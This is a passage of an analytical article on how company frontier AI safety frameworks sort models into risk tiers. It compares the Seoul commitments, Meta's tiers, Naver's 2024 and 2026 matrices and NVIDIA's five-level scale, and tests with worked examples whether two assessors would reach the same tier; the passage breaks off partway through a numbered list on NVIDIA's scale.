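# High-risk and low-risk tiers for general-purpose and narrow AI models in company safety frameworks

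## Risk tiers in company AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework, or company framework for short, is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, surveyed company practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In that survey, severe harm means serious injury to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Companies worry most that such harm could come from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from large cyberattacks, or from AI systems that act outside human control.

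Many of these policies sort models into risk tiers, which are named levels, such as "low" or "high", that determine what precautions a model gets. Most companies define the threshold, or boundary, between two tiers by describing what a model can do, and then test for those capabilities. A few use other criteria, most clearly the South Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Both have assigned models to tiers largely based on each model's generality and intended use, which requires no measurement.

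### The Seoul commitments

Three companies had frameworks before anyone at a summit asked for them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in September 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. OpenAI followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three frameworks.

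The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The company must also describe what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and it must not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back down.

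Two passages at the end of that text are important for risk tiers. The first defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model built for a single task falls outside the commitments, whatever it can do. The second lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not settle who must be able to make that assessment. The companies undertook to do it themselves and to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

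The timing suggests that the promise had an effect. Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, within a month of signing, and by March 2025, just after the summit in France, METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, up from three. But compliance was incomplete. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, yet that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve frameworks. METR's index page from the same month, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments carried no penalty for these shortfalls, though California has since legally required large developers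 to publish frameworks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own compliance document.

### What a tier does

A risk tier links a judgement about a model to an action the company takes. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as it stood in May 2026, sets out these links unusually plainly. Its judgements all concern "threat scenarios", which are detailed paths to a catastrophe, such as a small group of unskilled people succeeding at complex biological laboratory work.

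| Tier | Judgement about the model | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute, or deploying it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only under the same condition as for "high" |

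Meta's testers first examine the model before anyone adds safeguards, and try to bring out its full ability (known as elicitation). The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the tier, which determines how closely Meta must guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and what must happen before release. If the tier is "high", engineers add safeguards and the company assesses the remaining risk. Meta can release the model only if that risk would count as moderate or lower.

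The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure and finds that its members typically use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further protection. The company meets the second when its protection is good enough for training or release to go ahead. This structure is attractive because a company can write it down before the dangerous ability exists, when nobody yet has a product to defend.

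Other companies attach different consequences to their tiers. Under Naver's 2024 framework, a system could be released with monitoring, opened only to authorised users, or withheld, depending on its risk. NVIDIA's levels mainly determine who must approve a model and how much paperwork it needs. The same tier name can therefore mean different things at different companies. A "high" model at Meta can still be released with safeguards, while "high risk" in Naver's 2024 matrix meant that the company would not deploy the system.

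A model placed one tier too low is released to the public without protections the company thought necessary for models of that kind, while one placed too high may be needlessly withheld or limited to a few approved customers. Meta separates its "moderate" and "high" tiers solely by whether a model "could substantially contribute", and two executives make that judgment.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

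The Seoul text left companies free to choose what a threshold is made of, and in practice there are four main materials.

A company can assign a model's risk tier by its intended use, as stated by the developer, and its generality, or how many kinds of task it can do. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an object-detection model that monitors stock levels in a shop, which would rank below the same type of model detecting surgical instruments in a hospital. An assessor can assign the tier from a product plan, before the model exists.

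A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, regardless of what its developer intended. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers call this improvement uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than without it. Applying such a threshold requires tests good enough to find the ability if the model has it.

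A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but a model's abilities also depend on its data and on what the developer does with it after training.

The remaining approach is to estimate the risk itself. Ideally, a company would state the most risk it will accept, known as its risk tolerance, as a yearly probability of a harm of a given size, and compare each model's estimated risk with that figure. This is difficult, especially for AI developers. Nuclear engineers can draw on historical failure rates for their components, but AI developers, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, mostly rely on qualitative estimates and get what numbers they have from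 expert opinion. NVIDIA partly follows this approach by scoring each hazard from 1 to 64 based on how likely, how severe and how hard to observe it is. Its engineers can use these scores to rank hazards, but the scores do not correspond to specific probabilities of specific losses.

The four criteria roughly trade ease of checking against closeness to actual harm. A count of operations is the easiest to check and the furthest removed from harm. An estimate of yearly risk addresses harm directly but is the hardest to check, and capability tests fall somewhere between. Intended use is harder to check than it looks, because deciding whether a product description fits a category requires interpretation. Companies also combine criteria. NVIDIA's scale uses intended use, a list of capabilities and the model's degree of autonomy. The listed capabilities are those the model is designed to have, which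 may differ from what testers would find.

### General-purpose, narrow and definite

A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot can draft a letter, correct a computer program and answer a question about chemistry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, uses much the same definition and adds that people often adapt such models to particular fields. A narrow model is one its developer built for a single task or a few related tasks, such as translating text or spotting faults on a production line.

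"General-purpose" and "narrow" describe the model, while intended use describes the developer's plan for it. A bank may use a general-purpose model only to sort customer complaints. The product is then narrow, but the model inside it can still do everything it could do before. Naver's term "special purpose" refers to use, although it looks like a synonym for "narrow", and the example in its 2024 framework is the making of biochemical weapons. Guardrails, which are technical or policy measures that restrict what a model will do or who may use it, can block a use without removing the underlying ability.

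A threshold is definite, in the sense used here, if independent assessors working from the same evidence would agree on which side of it a model falls. A definite threshold need not be quantitative, meaning stated as a number on a defined measurement. For example, any two people would agree on whether "the public can download the model's weights." A threshold that includes a number can also be indefinite. In its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), Naver planned to reassess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, but it named no test of performance and offered the amount of training compute only as an indicator of it. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the sixfold increase had happened.

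A definite threshold lets outsiders check a company's verdict. Without one, the Seoul requirement that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached means little. But a threshold can be definite and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted models by the length of their names.

### How many companies use capability thresholds

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company frameworks found capability thresholds in nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve companies described deployment safeguards, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had other ways of deciding which models needed them. METR also found a commitment to full elicitation, meaning testing that brings out a model's full capabilities, in seven of the nine frameworks with thresholds and in none of the other three. This is to be expected, since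 a company that does not classify models by their tested capabilities has less reason to make that commitment.

The figure of nine is generous, because METR counted any company that had capability thresholds, even indefinite ones. It included G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, which has a threshold for the point at which a model "could facilitate biological security threats", wording so broad that, read strictly, it might cover a textbook. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict or check a company's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit, so readers have to infer them from the responses a company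 has chosen.

As of late November 2026, METR had not updated its comparison since December 2025, so twelve and nine remain its latest totals, but several of the documents it compared have changed. Anthropic's policy, which METR had compared in version 2.2, had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's running index, *Published company policies*. Meta had renamed and rewritten its framework by May. On 7 July, Naver replaced its matrix with the one in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), under which staff sort whole services by their field, breadth of use and likely impact on people. The new matrix contains no capability threshold either, so Naver would still be an exception if METR counted again. Also in July, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,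 Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

Two people can test a threshold by applying it separately to the same model. Each gets the company's framework and a file on the model, which covers what its developer built it for, who will be able to use it, what testers have got it to do, and how much computing power went into its training. Each then names a tier and the words in the framework that settle it, without knowing the other's answer. If they name different tiers, comparing the words they relied on will usually show where the disagreement starts. Naver's 2024 matrix is an easy place to begin because it has only four cells.

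## Placing a model in Naver's risk matrix

Naver, which builds the HyperCLOVA X large language models, divided severe AI risks into two kinds in its June 2024 framework: loss of control, where people can no longer influence an AI system, and misuse, where someone uses a system to cause harm. The matrix covers only misuse. An assessor places a system in the matrix by deciding whether its purpose is general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. Naver assigned a label and an action to each combination.

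| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | "Low risk": deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | "Risk identified": withhold the system until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
| Special purpose | "Risk identified": open the system only to authorised users | "High risk": do not deploy the system |

"Risk identified" appears twice in the matrix with different actions, so staff need to know the cell as well as the label. Naver (2024) posted the same matrix on its Clova website in August 2024. The PDF on the company's main site lists the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver founded that center in March 2026, so it must have reissued the document since then without changing the matrix.

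The Korean original of Naver (2024) differs from the English version in ways that affect where a model is placed in the matrix. The Korean defines misuse as a risk that exists regardless of how technically advanced the system is, a clause missing from the English. This may be why the matrix doesn't include test results. If the risk depends on the field where people use a system, an assessor needs to know the field first.

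### Three models in the matrix

Two assessors could disagree about where to place a chatbot built on HyperCLOVA X that members of the public will use to draft letters and look things up. Both would agree that its purpose is general, but they could rate its need for guardrails differently. One sees nothing dangerous in the planned uses and rates the need as low, so Naver releases the chatbot and monitors it. The other notices that Naver's own example of a technical guardrail is a safety update to HyperCLOVA X models, concludes that these models need guardrails, and rates the need as high, so Naver has to delay the release.

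The more cautious assessor could also cite an April 2024 contest that Naver held with government agencies and other companies, in which participants got language models to give biased and discriminatory answers. It is unclear whether these answers should count, because the contest covered harms ranging from disinformation to illegal content, while the English framework describes misuse as deliberate manipulation "to catastrophic effect".

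A tool that proposes new proteins to drug researchers is a narrow model, but Naver's question is about the model's purpose, and the answer depends on which language the assessor reads. The English PDF gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special use. Designing medicines is not weaponization, so an assessor could call the tool general-purpose. The example in the Korean original is the development of biochemical substances, which include proteins, so the tool's purpose is special.

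Naver almost certainly meant the Korean wording. Under the English wording, the matrix would allow the company to open a weapons tool to authorised users as long as the tool had little need for guardrails. Naver's English press release from the same day also used the milder example, "biochemical material development".

The assessors must still rate the tool's need for guardrails. A tool that designs helpful proteins might also design toxins, and anyone who thinks it needs a filter against this will rate the need "high". Careful assessors could place the protein tool in any of the four cells, with outcomes ranging from open release to a ban.

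The last case, which Naver anticipated, is a general-purpose model that can also guide a user through laboratory biochemistry. For general uses, staff must build guardrails that block special-use capabilities. The model therefore belongs in the general-purpose row with a high need for guardrails, and Naver withholds it until they are in place.

But the assessor has to know that the model has this biochemical skill, and on a product plan the model looks exactly like the chatbot. Naver named no test of that skill, and the datasets it listed (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ) came from research on Korean culture and society. An assessor who reads only the plan will therefore answer "low", but would answer "high" after trying some laboratory questions on the model.

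The English instructions also leave room for disagreement about this model. Staff must decide a system's purpose by determining whether it "can cause potential harm in special use cases". Taken literally, this is a test of ability, and it would move the model into the special-purpose row, where the action is "do not deploy". The Korean instructions are clearer. Staff first check whether the system is meant for a special field and, if so, whether harm could arise there. This keeps the model in the general-purpose row.

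### When the need for guardrails is "high"

All three cases can depend on the need for guardrails, but Naver gave no criterion for when that need is high. According to the English version of the framework, teams from across the company should "identify and calculate the probability of risks" over a system's whole life, but Naver did not explain how to calculate the probability or how large it must be to count as high. In the Korean version, teams only assess whether a risk could arise, without calculating its probability.

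Naver also didn't specify whether assessors should judge a system before or after engineers have added guardrails. If engineers have already trained the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, one assessor could rate its need for guardrails as low because it has them, while another could rate the need as high because the model would be dangerous without them. Meta avoids this problem by assessing each model both before and after engineers add guardrails.

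A deeper problem is that the rating already includes the precaution it is supposed to select. Anyone who rates a system as having a high need for guardrails has decided that it needs them, and the matrix's instruction is then to withhold the system until it has some. The matrix does add that the guardrails must come before release and, for special-purpose systems, that access must be limited. But the assessor must judge how dangerous the system is, which is the difficult part, before using the matrix.

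The columns are also inconsistent with the actions listed under them. A special-purpose system with a low need for guardrails is available only to authorised users, but that restriction is itself a guardrail. The inconsistency is clearer in Korean, which uses the same term, "safety measures", for both the column and the restriction on users. Similarly, in the general-purpose row, Naver wanted guardrails on special-use capabilities without limiting this to systems with a high need for them.

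The columns are best read as referring to guardrails beyond those each row already requires. Naver did not write this, though, and an assessor who reads the columns literally would rarely find that a general-purpose language model has a low need for guardrails.

### Whether "Do not deploy" is permanent

Naver's matrix rules out deploying a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails. For a general-purpose system with the same need, it rules out deployment only "until additional safety measures are taken". Naver treated the special-purpose combination as unlikely, writing that such cases may exist "in theory".

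In its press release, Naver described a softer rule, under which it would withhold all systems needing extensive safety measures, "regardless of their intended use", until further technical and policy measures had reduced their risks enough. Parts of the framework support this rule. The framework's general instructions for systems that need guardrails are to delay deployment until staff have reduced the risks, with no exception for special-purpose systems.

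The two can be reconciled if "do not deploy" describes the system only as it stands on the day of the assessment. If engineers then add guardrails and assessors review the system again, they may find the need for guardrails low, which would move the system into the cell for authorised users. This works only if assessors judge systems with their guardrails in place, which Naver left open.

The strict reading gives the team behind the protein tool little reason to build a toxin filter, because a tool that needs one can never reach a laboratory, even if the filter is perfect. Yet a general chatbot with an equally good filter can reach the whole public. Under the softer reading, the team should build the filter. The press release makes the softer reading more likely, but an outsider who had only the matrix would reasonably conclude that Naver had banned such tools.

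### The sixfold trigger

Naver defined loss of control as the "severe disempowerment of the human species" and used a separate scale for it, based on how advanced a system is. Its levels are hyperscale AI, frontier AI and future AI. The three-monthly reviews and the extra review after a sixfold rise in performance applied only to frontier systems. Naver put off any decision about future systems until their abilities became clearer, and the English table gives no review cycle for hyperscale systems.

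An assessor must therefore first decide whether a model is at the frontier. Naver defines frontier systems as those with the highest capabilities that exist or will exist within a few years, so the answer depends on what other companies have built. It is unclear how this applies to Naver's own models. The same document describes its Korean-language model as "hyperscale", which, read literally, would mean that the model needs no regular review. Naver probably used the word loosely, since a scale that exempted its own flagship model would have been of little use.

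"Sixfold" sounds exact, but its meaning depends on the measure:

- On a test marked out of 100%, a model that rises from 15% to 90% has improved sixfold. One that starts at 20% can never do so, because even a perfect score is only five times as high.
- If a model's error rate falls from 12% to 2%, it makes a sixth as many mistakes, but its score has risen only from 88% to 98%, or by about a ninth.
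- If engineers use six times as many arithmetic operations to train a new model, its abilities may improve by much more or much less than six times.

Naver leaned towards the last of these measures, reasoning that performance usually rises with a model's size. The Korean version is slightly firmer than the English because it allows staff to use the approximate amount of training compute as the standard for measuring ability, but it does not require them to. If Naver had defined the trigger as six times the training compute, two people with the training records could have agreed on whether a model had reached it, though they would have missed any improvement that engineers made after training.

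The sixfold threshold also needs a starting point. The Korean text compares a system with its earlier ability but doesn't give a date. Suppose Naver trains three new models, each twice as capable as the one before. The last is eight times as capable as the original but only twice as capable as its predecessor, so whether it triggers an extra review depends on which model it is compared with. If the count restarts at each quarterly review, the system must improve sixfold within three months to trigger an extra one. Steady growth at that rate would multiply performance by 1,296 in a year. Such a trigger would therefore respond to a sudden jump, such as the arrival of a much larger model, but leave steady improvement to the quarterly reviews.

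The Korean original also makes it less clear why performance should set the timetable. Naver stated there that loss of control is not the kind of risk that keeps rising as performance improves, though some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. Regular checks make sense if a danger might appear suddenly, but timing them by a multiple of past performance is harder to justify, because nobody knows how many multiples away the danger is.

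The scale set a timetable for reviews but no threshold for acting on their findings. Whatever prompted a review, Naver did not describe what staff would test or what result would lead them to stop work on a system.

### How SaferAI scored the 2024 framework

Naver was much clearer about who would make decisions, so two assessors who disagreed about the protein tool would at least have known where to take the dispute. The Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a working group chose which issues to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee had the final say.

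The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the framework in an assessment for SaferAI show the same contrast. Naver got 90% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, a score only OpenAI matched, but 10% overall, which put it eleventh of the twelve companies. It got 18% for governance as a whole, 8% for its measures to reduce risk, 7% for identifying risks and 7% for analysing and evaluating them, a category that covers risk tolerance and thresholds. On any single criterion, a score of 10% meant that the company had barely acknowledged the matter.

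These scores reflect Naver's written commitments. Its staff may have followed more exact rules than the company published. If so, the low score for thresholds would be unfair to them, but outsiders still couldn't check their judgments.

### The 2026 matrix

In version 2.0, its July 2026 framework for services, Naver calls the earlier document a "Beta". Staff first decide whether a service belongs to a special domain, which covers high-risk areas, or to the general domain. They classify general services by whether their scope of use is broad or narrow. They also judge whether the service could have a high or low impact on the people and values Naver wants to protect. The people are users, other members of society and participants in the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

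The matrix has two columns for impact, but Naver printed only one cell for broad services and one for narrow services. The written explanation below it fills some of the gaps. Read together with that explanation, the matrix gives these results:

| Service | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain | "High" risk: assess the impact before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards | "Notable" risk: establish suitable safety measures in advance |
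| General domain, broad scope | "Notable" risk: establish suitable safety measures in advance | Not covered by the explanation |
| General domain, narrow scope | "Notable" risk, according to the explanation | "Low" risk: establish safety measures, then respond to problems and improve the service after launch |

Naver's explanation of the matrix has no tier for a broad service with a low impact. Staff could apply the matrix's single cell for broad services to both levels of impact, which would make the risk "notable". But they would then have to read the cell for narrow services the same way, which would make a narrow service with a high impact "low" risk. In the explanation, Naver rates every broad service with a high expected impact as "notable". Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a narrow service and still choose different tiers, because one relied on the matrix and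 the other on the text below it.

Naver notes that impact may change as a service's scope expands, so it may have assumed that broad services have a high impact and narrow services a low one. The missing combinations would seldom arise if that were true, but a narrow service can have a high impact. For example, a wrong answer from an app that only identifies wild mushrooms could kill someone.

The new matrix is clearly better in one respect. An assessor now judges the possible harm and then reads off the precaution, so the judgment no longer presupposes the precaution. But the matrix still does not define "high" impact. Naver has since added detail about the kinds of harm to look for. 정's *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, a news report on how Naver has applied version 2.0, describes a list of 110 risks and a toolkit for evaluating a service's answers for both harmfulness and usefulness. The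 list helps assessors consider the same harms, but they could still disagree about how much harm makes the impact high.

The top tier is also much less strict than in the 2024 matrix, because it now requires assessment instead of ruling out release. No tier requires staff to withhold a service. Naver promises to use its safety evaluations to determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but it does not publish those standards or commit to withholding a service that fails them.

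### High-impact AI in Korean law

Naver defines the special domain as the areas in which companies use "high-impact AI", a category from South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), CSET's English translation of the Act as passed in January 2025, defines high-impact AI as AI systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of the areas the Act lists.

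Those areas are energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree.

The list gives Naver's assessors specific uses to check for, and two people can usually agree on whether a service assesses loans or grades schoolchildren. In 2024, assessors had to guess what Naver meant by "special".

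The second part of the legal definition is less exact. The Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee explains the test in BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), which discusses guidelines the science ministry had issued by October 2025. A company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area, then judges whether the effect on people's lives, safety or rights is likely to be significant. To judge significance, it weighs the importance of the rights at stake and how much the system increases the risk to them. The ministry encouraged companies to use measurements but not to rely on them entirely, since they should also consider a system's benefits and whether society accepts it.

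Two days before the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days* reported industry complaints that the scope of high-impact AI was ambiguous. The ministry adopted revised guidelines on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). A company that is still unsure can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact. This is an advantage over the 2024 matrix, under which only Naver could settle a doubtful case. But the ministry rules only on the legal category, so Naver must still choose the system's tier in its own matrix.

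Naver's wording suggests that the special domain includes every service in the listed areas, whether or not its effect is significant. Otherwise, the cell for special services with a low impact would be almost empty, because the law counts a system as high-impact only if its effect could be significant.

The action in the top tier also follows the law closely. Under Article 35 of the Act, as it appears in the guideline on AI impact assessment, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), a company that offers a product or service using high-impact AI must try to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. Naver goes slightly further: it commits to carrying out the assessment and to continuing to evaluate the service after launch.

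The borrowed list changes where the three earlier examples fall in the matrix. The list doesn't mention biochemistry or protein design, so the protein tool moves from the special row of the 2024 matrix, as the Korean version defined it, to the general domain with a narrow scope, unless it counts as part of a medical device or a health care service. Under Naver's explanation, it is then a "notable" risk if the assessor thinks it could have a high impact, and a "low" one otherwise. Either way, the matrix does not limit it to authorised users, whereas the 2024 matrix would have.

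Version 2.0 classifies both the chatbot and the general-purpose model that can help with biochemistry as broad services in the general domain. It drops the instruction to keep special-use capabilities off limits and does not mention biochemical weapons. An assessor could still consider these weapons under the protection of life and physical safety, but nothing in the matrix would prompt this. The services most likely to reach the top tier are now those that make important decisions about individuals, such as loan assessments, whereas the 2024 matrix dealt with catastrophic misuse.

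### From models to services

Naver gives three reasons for the change. The company now builds AI into many of its services, including search and shopping, and the same model can pose different risks in each. In 2024, a typical service sent every request to one large language model. Many services now combine several models, some from other companies, and the combination can create risks that no single model has. The AI Basic Act has also changed what the company must do. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) quotes Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, as saying at the launch that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to designing and running services for tens of millions of people.

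These are good reasons for assessing each service, since a model that suggests shoes to one customer and advises another on a loan should not have the same tier for both uses. The case for no longer giving the model its own tier is weaker. If a model can help someone make a toxin, every service built on it has that ability, and a team that assesses only its own shopping assistant may have no reason to look for it. Naver's AI Safety Center is supposed to manage safety "from the model to the service", but the matrix has tiers only for services.

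The change is also smaller in some respects than the announcement suggested. Lee describes a move from a single standard centred on performance to one based on context, use and impact. That description fits the old loss-of-control scale, but the misuse matrix sorted systems by use from the beginning. In the 2024 Korean version, Naver defined an AI system as including both models and services, and labelled the matrix's four cells by level of "AI service risk".

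Naver removed the part of its framework that depended on performance. Version 2.0 builds on the misuse risks of 2024 and does not mention loss of control, so the quarterly reviews and the sixfold trigger are gone. Naver gives no reason. But near the end of the document it says that AI agents, including its own shopping agent, are starting to reason and act for themselves within limits that users set, and it promises to examine any risks that need a new definition as a result.

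## Scoring a model on NVIDIA's five-level scale

NVIDIA gives its assessors a table of examples to compare a model with, whereas Naver's assessors had to decide for themselves what counted as "special" or "high". Simkin and colleagues describe two assessments in the version of the framework that applies from August 2025. Staff carry out the preliminary assessment while still designing a product, and use it to place the product on one of five levels, MR1 to MR5 (for "model risk"). In the detailed assessment, they study the product's architecture, look for specific hazards and score each one from 1 to 64.

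For the preliminary assessment, staff give the model separate ratings from 1 to 5 for its intended industry, its planned capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The highest rating becomes the model's level, so a model rated 1, 3 and 1 is at level 3.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Responds to requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
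| 2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document test results and safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities" | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, then approval by the business unit's leader |
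| 5 | No entry | "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment, then approval by an independent committee |

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running a program or sending a message. A deterministic agent always responds to the same input in the same way. NVIDIA calls the table's entries non-exhaustive, so an assessor whose product isn't listed, such as a model for lawyers, has to judge which entry is closest.

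Engineers have the same duties at levels 1 and 2, so choosing between those two levels has no practical effect. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters much more, because from level 4 someone other than the engineers must approve the model. At level 5 an "independent committee" must approve it. NVIDIA's example is its own AI ethics committee, so "independent" presumably means independent of the team that built the product.

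Taking the highest rating prevents a harmless industry from offsetting a dangerous capability, as it could if staff averaged the ratings. It also means that several moderate ratings do not add up to a higher level. An app for retouching holiday photographs is at level 3 because it manipulates images, although it gets 1 for entertainment and 1 for autonomy. A surgical robot that runs on a non-deterministic agent is also at level 3, with 3 for healthcare and 3 for autonomy.

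### A shop camera, a molecule designer and a chatbot

A camera system that monitors stock in a shop scores 1 for its use in retail, 1 for object detection and 1 for autonomy, because it only reports what it detects. If a hospital uses the same kind of model to find surgical instruments, the rating for use and the level both rise to 3. Both examples are NVIDIA's, and the table gives sensible ratings for them.

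Assessors could disagree about the autonomy rating even for a product this simple. Suppose the model monitors the entrance and locks the door when the shop is full, without asking anyone. Because it always reacts to the same image in the same way, one assessor could call it a deterministic agent and rate it level 2. Another could call it an autonomous agent acting without user approval and rate it level 5, which would send it to the ethics committee. Simkin and colleagues write that a fully autonomous detector at a shop entrance is riskier than a supervised one, but they don't say how many levels higher it should be.

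A model that proposes new molecules is easier to place, because it gets 3 for molecule discovery. Its rating for use is 3 if NVIDIA intends it for healthcare and 1 if NVIDIA has no industry in mind, so the model is at level 3 either way. Only a military customer or a more autonomous version would raise the level. Two assessors would probably agree on level 3, whereas they could have placed the similar protein tool in any cell of Naver's 2024 matrix.

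The level may still be inappropriate despite this agreement. At level 3, the engineers who built the model also document its safeguards, and NVIDIA doesn't require anyone else to approve it. The preliminary assessment can make parts of the detailed one mandatory, so the model may get some further scrutiny. NVIDIA also suggests adapting MoleculeNet, a public collection of chemistry tests, to find out whether a model can generate toxic compounds, but it doesn't say what result would move a model to level 4.

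The chatbot is the hardest of the three. Suppose NVIDIA builds one that members of the public can use to draft letters, translate documents and correct computer code. It has no intended industry, which is a 1, and it only responds to requests, which is also a 1. Its level therefore depends entirely on its capabilities, and three entries in the table describe them accurately:

- **Level 2, "text generation".** Everything the chatbot produces is text. Engineers document the test results and nobody else has to approve it.
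- **Level 4, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities".** Writing letters, translating and programming are different skills, and the developer could list them. The business unit's leader must approve the chatbot.
- **Level 5, "wide-variety of undefined capabilities".** Nobody can list everything the chatbot can do, because users keep finding new tasks for it. The committee must approve it.

An assessor could settle this by choosing the highest entry that fits, just as staff choose the highest of the three ratings. This is the most natural reading of the rule, and it puts the chatbot at level 5. But almost any modern language model can do many kinds of task, so "text generation" would then apply only to unusually limited models, such as one that turns a spreadsheet into product descriptions.

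It is also unclear how "distinct" capabilities differ from "undefined" ones. Most plausibly, distinct capabilities are those a developer has identified and tested, and undefined ones are whatever else the model can do. If so, two teams with identical chatbots could arrive at different levels because one had written a longer list of capabilities. That team would have considered more abilities, but its chatbot would still have any abilities the team left off the list.

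### No intended industry

The scale gives a model the lowest rating for use if its developer leaves its purpose open, but the highest rating for capabilities if its developer leaves those undefined. The rating for use doesn't affect a chatbot already at level 5, but it matters if the assessor has classified the chatbot as text generation, because the intended industry can then determine the level. The chatbot is at level 2 if it has no intended industry, level 3 if NVIDIA names hospitals as the customers, and level 4 if NVIDIA names the armed forces. Yet hospitals and armed forces can also use a chatbot that has no intended industry.

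NVIDIA requires a new assessment when a product's use changes. If a product for transportation becomes a product for defence, for example, it moves from level 3 to level 4, and the business unit's leader must approve it before release. Staff also repeat an assessment when "pre-defined thresholds" are met, such as when the technology matures or someone significantly modifies a component, but the framework does not give the thresholds. This approach works best when NVIDIA controls the product. When it publishes a model for anyone to download, it may never learn that a customer is using the model for a different purpose.

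Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a method this simple has "known challenges around reliability". They don't explain what these are, but the chatbot is a good example of one, since careful assessors could agree on all the facts and still place it at any of three levels. They still consider the three criteria a better proxy for risk than a compute threshold.

### Moving a model from level 5 to level 4

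Staff may not treat ordinary safeguards as a reason to lower a model's initial level. In NVIDIA's example, a self-driving car's perception system stays at level 3 even if it perceives perfectly and has backup systems. This rule makes sense because a failure on the road can kill people however good the engineering is, so someone should check the engineering. It is also clearer than Naver's 2024 framework, which left assessors unsure whether to judge a system with or without its guardrails.

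But NVIDIA makes an exception for restrictions on use. Staff can move a model from level 5 to level 4 in two steps:

1. They define the conditions in which the model will operate, which NVIDIA calls its operational design domain, and test how well the model works in them.
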